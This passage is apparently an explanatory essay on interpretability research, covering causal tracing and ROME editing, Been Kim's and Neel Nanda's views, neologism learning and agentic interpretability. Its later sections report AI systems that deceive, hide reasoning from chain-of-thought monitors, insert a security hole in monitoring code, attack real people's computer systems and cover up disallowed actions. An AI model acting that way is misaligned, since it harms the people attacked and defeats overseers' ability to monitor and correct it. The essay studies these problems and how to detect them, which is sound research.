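3. The researcher repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved output at one place, and records how much of the lost probability returns.

If restoring one place brought the probability back to 0.462, it would recover half the loss, which is a tracing effect of 0.5. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring one alone may have little effect.

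Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Averaging over 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found strong effects in the MLPs of the middle layers at the subject's last token. They developed an editing method called ROME, which replaces a fact by changing the weights of a single MLP. In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default, a choice based on the averaged tracing results.

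In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) looked at individual facts instead of averages. Peter Hase, the first author, did the work as a student researcher at Google, where Kim and the last author, Asma Ghandeharioun, were based. They traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well away from layer 6, for example in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should edit those facts poorly at layer 6 and better at the layers where the effect peaks.

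The researchers used ROME to insert a falsehood, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, at each of nine layers in turn. They measured success by the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) ÷ (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.99. Then they tried to predict the score from the layer they had edited, from the tracing effect at that layer, or from both. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for.

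| Used for the prediction | R² |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether causal tracing, which estimates where a language model stores a fact, predicts how well editing a given layer changes that fact. Adding the tracing effect to a regression that already included the choice of layer raised the share of variance explained in edit success by 0.001. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

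These figures are a weak test of tracing because the edited layer leaves little variation for tracing to explain. ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the edited layer probably predicts success so well mainly because edits to the last layer fail. Even so, tracing accounted for only about 2% of the remaining variation (0.001 out of 0.053). Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the edited layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

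Causal tracing helped most on an artificial task called Fact Forcing, in which the edit must make the model give the true answer despite a noisy subject. It makes sense that tracing helped most here, because this task resembles it most closely. But tracing still added only about 3 points, and nobody needs to edit a model for noisy inputs of this kind.

### What defenders of localization can answer

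Researchers use causal tracing to find where a model carries information about a fact as it runs. That may be a different question from where a change will alter the model's answer, which is what someone editing the model wants to know. Hase and colleagues make this argument themselves, and they don't reject the tracing results. Tracing helped draw attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when applied there than at other tokens.

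They also suggest how an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Suppose, in a much simplified model, that layers 6, 12 and 18 contribute 0, 4 and 0 to the preference for "Seattle" over "Paris", so the fact is stored in layer 12. Changing any one of the three contributions by −6 brings the total to −2, and the model answers "Paris", so an edit to layer 6 works even though the fact was never there. In a real model, the layers in between would transform the added signal, and Hase and colleagues find it surprising that ROME works across so many layers.

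Another defence is that tracing doesn't point to a single layer. *But is it really in Rome?*, an online investigation of the method, observes that the effect is spread over several consecutive MLPs, whereas ROME changes only one. Hase and colleagues tested this defence by editing five layers at once, the same number they restored in tracing. The match between tracing and editing results did not improve.

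The study tested two models, the larger of which was GPT-J, on short English prompts about simple facts, so its results might not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge. They did hold on a second dataset, with a second way of locating facts, and when the researchers measured whether an edit carried over to paraphrases or changed answers about similar subjects.

The finding affects many earlier studies that identified a component, changed it, and took the resulting change in behaviour as proof that they had found the right one. Such an experiment doesn't show that the component was necessary, or that changing another would have worked less well. In the Stanford lecture, Kim concluded that researchers should not use editing to validate a claim about location, and probably should not use location to justify an editing method. The first conclusion seems well supported. The second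 is less certain for methods other than causal tracing, because Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point.

### What Kim expects from circuit-level work

Neither paper tests circuit analysis as a whole. Feature visualization helps researchers guess what the units in a circuit do, and causal tracing identifies layers, not complete mechanisms. Kim gives her broader view in her talks and co-authored work.

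Kim seems to have said little in public about single neurons. Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019) described her as wanting to measure how much a specific, high-level concept contributes to a decision, and CAVs do this with directions across a whole layer. That suggests she finds neurons a poor starting point, though a preference for concepts isn't an argument against neurons. Her December 2023 talk doesn't discuss them. The case against labelling a unit from its visualization comes from a paper that Geirhos led, so it isn't necessarily Kim's personal view.

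In that talk, Kim was cautiously favourable towards mechanistic interpretability. She said that it "may provide foundational insight" that brings people closer to communicating with machines, provided that researchers keep a goal in view. She argued that someone who wants to cure cancer doesn't pick a gene at random and study a random aspect of it.

Kim said that her own work fell into many of the categories of interpretability research, such as saliency maps and feature visualization, that researchers had pursued for years, and "that didn't go very well". She said researchers had assumed that machines use the same concepts as people, and had looked at pixels because people can see pixels. She thought they would have noticed the failure much earlier if they had set a clear, measurable goal. For example, to find out whether a feature raises or lowers an output, they could simply change the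 feature slightly, many times, and watch the output.

Kim supports basic research but objects to methods that offer no way of telling whether they work. In an undated essay, *Google Brain researcher Been Kim envisions a scientific approach to interpretability*, she called for "going back to the basics" and studying AI models as objects of scientific inquiry. In the Stanford lecture, she compared them to a newly discovered species, which one can observe in the wild or study in controlled experiments.

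Kim's most direct assessment of circuits is in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), written with Hewitt, Nanda and two others. Kim and colleagues propose that models should help users understand them through conversation, but concede that this may miss important behaviour, particularly if a model is deceptive. Circuit finding aims for "exhaustive and precise" mechanisms, so that researchers can reliably detect and manipulate behaviours such as deception. They therefore consider inspective methods, which open up the model and treat it as a passive object of study, potentially a better fit for high-stakes uses such as auditing a model for hidden goals.

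The reasoning is sound, because a deceptive model can give the same answers as an honest one, and only its internal workings might reveal the difference. But the paper presents an exhaustive account as an aim and doesn't claim that anyone has reached it. The weaker claim that looking inside helps has some practical support. In an interview about the race to read AI minds, Nanda described a contest in which teams had to discover a goal hidden in a model. Most succeeded, and the winner used a sparse autoencoder. The winner was one person in New York, who finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues competed as a separate team and did less well, so the result may owe as much to the researcher as to the tool.

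Nanda has since given up near-complete understanding as his team's main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved over the past year from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. In the accompanying talk, Nanda said the team had spent the first half of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations, and that he had learned little from it. The work became productive when the team started asking what it could do with the technique.

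The team now starts with a long-term need, such as preventing a model from recognizing that it is being tested, and looks for a related task it can study on current models. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they have to find an objective test of whether they have learned anything. Nanda said the old hope, to reverse engineer a model so fully that one could rule out deception, was too narrow a justification for the field. He still sees a need for deep investigation, for example to find out whether a model that put a security hole in monitoring code was confused or had a worse reason.

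Kim had asked for much the same discipline two years earlier, when she told researchers that if their method is an answer, they should know the question. She and Nanda differ more in their goals. Nanda wants to make advanced AI safe, while Kim's talk was mainly about a shared vocabulary through which people can learn from machines, which she also considers essential to safety.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to the DeepMind post, disputes this change of direction. It describes pure mechanistic interpretability as a slow bet that real understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance. If that is right, a two-week test could reject the most valuable work. The worry is reasonable, but delaying tests is also risky. Researchers developed saliency maps for years, and used them in medicine, before Kim and others tested whether the maps depended on what the network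 had learned.

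## Agentic interpretability and the collaboration with Neel Nanda

Kim argues for a shared vocabulary because she thinks machines divide up the world differently from people, so some machine concepts have no human name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 in the second game surprised expert players. It may have reflected a general idea about the position, but nobody has yet identified one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim conclude that people need new words both to name machine concepts and to teach human concepts to machines.

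They prefer words to complete descriptions because a useful word leaves out most of the detail. People would rarely use a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and they think an exact mechanistic account of a network is too specific in the same way. New words also discourage wishful labelling. For example, the name of the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI researchers found suggests that the network's concept of sentiment matches the human one, which is probably false.

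An obvious objection is that existing language can already describe any concept, if at greater length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be true but answer that long descriptions are hard to combine, whereas a short word like "house" combines easily, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the "can't" in their title.

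### How a model learns a new word

A language model has a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and it converts text into these vectors before the first layer. Neologism learning adds one token and trains only that token's embedding, e:

1. Researchers collect pairs of answers to ordinary questions. One answer, y⁺, shows the concept and the other, y⁻, does not.
2. They add a request with the new word to each question, such as "Give me a ___ answer". The question and the request together form the prompt x.
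3. They adjust e to minimize the average of a loss L(x, y⁺, y⁻), and leave every other weight in the model alone.

The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to y⁻. The word comes to mean whatever makes the preferred answers more likely, because the model is given no definition.

Activation steering changes the activations in a hidden layer while the model runs, whereas a neologism is part of the input text and every layer processes it like an ordinary word. Users can put "not" in front of it or combine it with other words, and if they leave it out, the model behaves exactly as before. Researchers train a CAV to separate examples and a neologism to produce answers, which should make the neologism better for control, given how poorly probe vectors steered in *AxBench*.

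The first experiments were small. In one, Google's open model Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number, while 10 random guesses would give 69%. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied. Another new word made it write longer answers on request. Both words conveyed a human concept to the model, so neither experiment tested whether machines have concepts that people lack.

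A third experiment did concern a machine concept. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for answers that were "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma wrote effusive prose, which it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" answers. The gap is modest, and the concept may not be new to humans, since English already has the word "effusive".

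Kim was also the last author of a fuller study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), which trained words for seven simple concepts on 700 questions and tested them on 100 others. It reports how much each word closed the gap between the model's normal answers and the training answers. For example, Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, which works out to answers of about two sentences.

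| Concept | New word | Model's own description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words also did well on five concepts from *AxBench*, and four of the words scored about as high as a prompt that spelled out the concept. However, the researchers had used such prompts to write the training answers, so these words mostly reproduced what an ordinary phrase could already do.

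The better evidence for the larger argument comes from a concept that is hard to put into words: answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time when the prompt used a new word for this concept, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. For plain short answers, examples worked better, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 74% for a new word. New words therefore seem most useful when people would struggle to write the instruction themselves.

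### Asking the model what the word means

Because the rest of the model is unchanged, researchers can ask it in English what a new word means. Hewitt and colleagues call the reply a self-verbalization. Gemma's self-verbalization of the word for wrong answers described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although nobody had trained the model on descriptions of the word.

The model could have invented such a reply, so the researchers tested it with a method they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's description and checked whether the same behaviour appeared. The descriptions in the table came from a twelve-question questionnaire, which Gemini condensed into one instruction for each concept. On average, these descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words.

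This test improves on taking a model's explanation at face value, but a description can pass it without being accurate. The description for wrong answers told the model, among other things, to reply with a random string of characters. That would produce wrong answers whatever the new word meant to Gemma, and it may explain why the description scored 127%, well beyond the training answers. Gemini may also have picked up some concepts from the style of Gemma's questionnaire replies. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the frequent use of "like", and it could equally apply to flattery or brevity.

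Hewitt and colleagues got their oddest result after asking Gemma for synonyms of the single-sentence word. Its list included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini's answers from 37 sentences to 4, even though Gemini had never encountered the new word. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. The transfer between models is striking, but a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing, so the "machine-only" claim needs to be tested with human readers.

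### Explanation as a conversation

A model that can answer questions about its concepts might also teach them. Kim paired these two ideas in an invited talk, *Agentic Interpretability and Neologism* (2025), and she and her co-authors set out the second in their June 2025 paper on agentic interpretability. Under this proposal, the model offers explanations the user did not think to request. The two interact over many turns, so each can correct misunderstandings. Each also builds a mental model of the other, with the model keeping track of what the user knows and the user learning how the model tends to behave.

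Kim and colleagues argue that a model with no representation of the user can explain what the user needs only by luck or by saying too much. The representation can be as simple as a note that the user has never heard of gravitational waves. They also value the user's understanding for its own sake, not only as a means to fix or trust the model. A forum post by Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), *Agentic Interpretability*, presents the idea as a strategy against gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over more and more decisions to systems they don't understand.

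The June paper is a position paper, and its examples are hypothetical. In one, a model trained on a project's experiments, code changes and discussions points out patterns that its developers have missed. In another, a language-model version of AlphaZero teaches a chess player a superhuman concept through puzzles just beyond the player's ability. The player could discuss the concept with the model, whereas the grandmasters in the earlier study had to learn from AlphaZero's moves alone.

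The most ambitious example is "open-model surgery", which Kim and colleagues compare to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. Researchers disable connections or amplify activations while they talk to the model. They tell it what they want to find out, and it tries to explain how its behaviour or internal state has changed. For example, they might suppress the activations that represent "this is a test" and ask whether the model now reads the prompt differently. Because they know what they altered, they can check the answer against it. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers chose.

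The idea is promising, but a wrong answer would be hard to interpret. An honest model might fail to detect the change and give a plausible guess, or the intervention might damage its ability to explain anything. To distinguish deception from ignorance, researchers would first need to know how often cooperative models answer such questions correctly.

### Why the proposal is hard to test

Kim and colleagues describe two goals, each with its own test. One is to improve the model. The dialogue should lead to a changed model whose answers score better on average than the original's on some measure, such as correctness, without large changes in other respects. For example, a model might tell a programmer that it understands a code base poorly and needs the documentation included in its instructions.

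Kim and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this only measures improvement, which other methods might achieve more easily. The objection seems right, because the programmer could add the documentation, get better code and learn almost nothing about the model.

When the goal is to learn from the model, users predict f on new cases, such as whether the model would rate a given answer as good. If the true value of f is unavailable, researchers must measure a practical result instead, such as a chess player's rating.

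The prediction test is more convincing, but it needs a control group. In an invented example, users predict a model's judgement on 20 new items. They get 11 right before a dialogue with the model and 16 right on a fresh set afterwards. A comparable group reads a static summary instead and goes from 11 to 14. The dialogue group improved by 5 items and the summary group by 3, so the dialogue's added benefit is 2 items.

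Even that estimate could be noise. With ten people per group, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.3 items, assuming that everyone in a group is equally able and each answer is independent. Fifty per group would reduce it to about 0.6, so a real study would need many participants to detect a benefit of this size.

Dialogue creates a further difficulty, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". In an ordinary user study, everyone can see the same heat map or list of rules. In a dialogue, a user's confused question changes the next explanation, so two users never receive quite the same treatment, and researchers cannot replay a conversation with one factor altered. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the same criticism, that the interpretation depends on the path the conversation took. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a report at the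 end, which others could check. This would help people compare conclusions, but it wouldn't make the experiment repeatable.

They also propose using language models as stand-ins for users during development, because human studies are slow and expensive. The "lack" result is a reason for caution, since a simulated student might learn from an explanation that works only between machines. The method would then get better at teaching models rather than people. Simulated users could help find conversations that fail badly, but testing whether people have understood still requires human studies.

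The neologism experiments test one part of the proposal, asking a model about a concept it has learned, but not whether a model that adapts to its user teaches better. Later work can be misleading on this point because the term now has a second meaning. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, use "agentic interpretability" for statistical tools that AI agents can easily read. They test whether a language model can answer questions about a fitted statistical model from its text description, so their results don't bear on human understanding.

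### Nanda's part, and where he and Kim differ

Nanda said he had largely helped with the paper's wording and framing, and called the ideas "Been's brainchild". He had no plans to work on the subject himself. His main aim remained to interpret models that might be deceptive, which he did not expect to be a strength of this approach.

He still thought the ideas were plausibly useful, partly because he likes to try simple methods first, and asking a model what it was doing is an obvious one. His team often found that careful prompting solved a problem without sparse autoencoders or other elaborate tools. He wanted a rigorous science of when such simple methods work, if only to show where other interpretability methods improve on them. By that standard, the control group in the example above should perhaps get an ordinary chatbot and a good list of questions, which would be harder to beat than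 a static summary.

Kim and Nanda discussed their views with Conor Griffin in *Explaining AI explainability*, an interview published in October 2025. Both want explanations to give users more power over AI systems. Nanda argued that it would be far harder for a system to deceive people who could inspect its thinking as well as its output. Kim compared a helpful model to a teacher who knows what the student has not yet understood.

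They also differ on chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Nanda told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he sees real reasons to expect it to be informative, but called it "very fragile" as a way to monitor models. Kim, whose doubt is more basic, told Griffin that machines think differently because they "were brought up differently", so people shouldn't assume that a model packages its ideas in human language as a person would.

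These positions are compatible because they concern different uses. A monitor only needs the text to reveal a harmful plan, while a student who wants to learn the model's concepts needs a fuller account of the model's thinking.

Recent evidence supports Nanda's worry about fragility. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings don't settle whether Kim is right that machine concepts fit human language poorly, because a model could leave its reasoning unwritten even if ordinary words could express it well.

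### Ignorance, manipulation and cooperation

A model may be unable to explain itself even if it tries. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that what models say about their output doesn't explain it, because it doesn't accurately reflect the process that produced the output. Kim and colleagues largely concede the point. Models don't necessarily know, for instance, that they handle long texts badly. When the proposal appeared online, a reader asked them how an AI system would get a good model of itself.

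Their answer in the paper is "co-discovery". The user suggests hypothetical cases, the model responds to them, and the two look for a pattern together, much as a friend's questions can help someone notice a habit. This is a good answer, but it means the evidence now comes from the model's behaviour in the test cases, and its explanations serve as hypotheses. A user could do much of this with a model that didn't try to explain itself, so experiments would have to show that the explanations help users find the pattern faster.

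A model that understands its users well might also be better at deceiving them. Kim and colleagues mention that a model's picture of the user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways, but they offer no specific safeguard. Nanda said he would hesitate to recommend such techniques as standard practice without better solutions to deception. He also expected companies to build something similar anyway, and wanted research on whether it makes models more willing or more able to deceive. Prediction tests could also help, by showing when a dialogue has made users more confident in a model but no better at predicting it.

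Finally, the method needs cooperative models. In June 2025, Kim and colleagues wrote that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and called this a crucial window in which people could catch up.

That premise looks weaker at the end of 2026. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents don't show that models usually mislead people who ask how they work, and the 2025 claim was only that models were not consistently engaged in severe deception. But users can no longer assume that a model is cooperating, and a friendly conversation is poor evidence that it is. Users can test their understanding of a concept, such as what the model considers a good answer, on new cases, and a false explanation should lower their scores. But if the model is hiding how it behaves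 in rare situations, the test cases may not include any of those situations.
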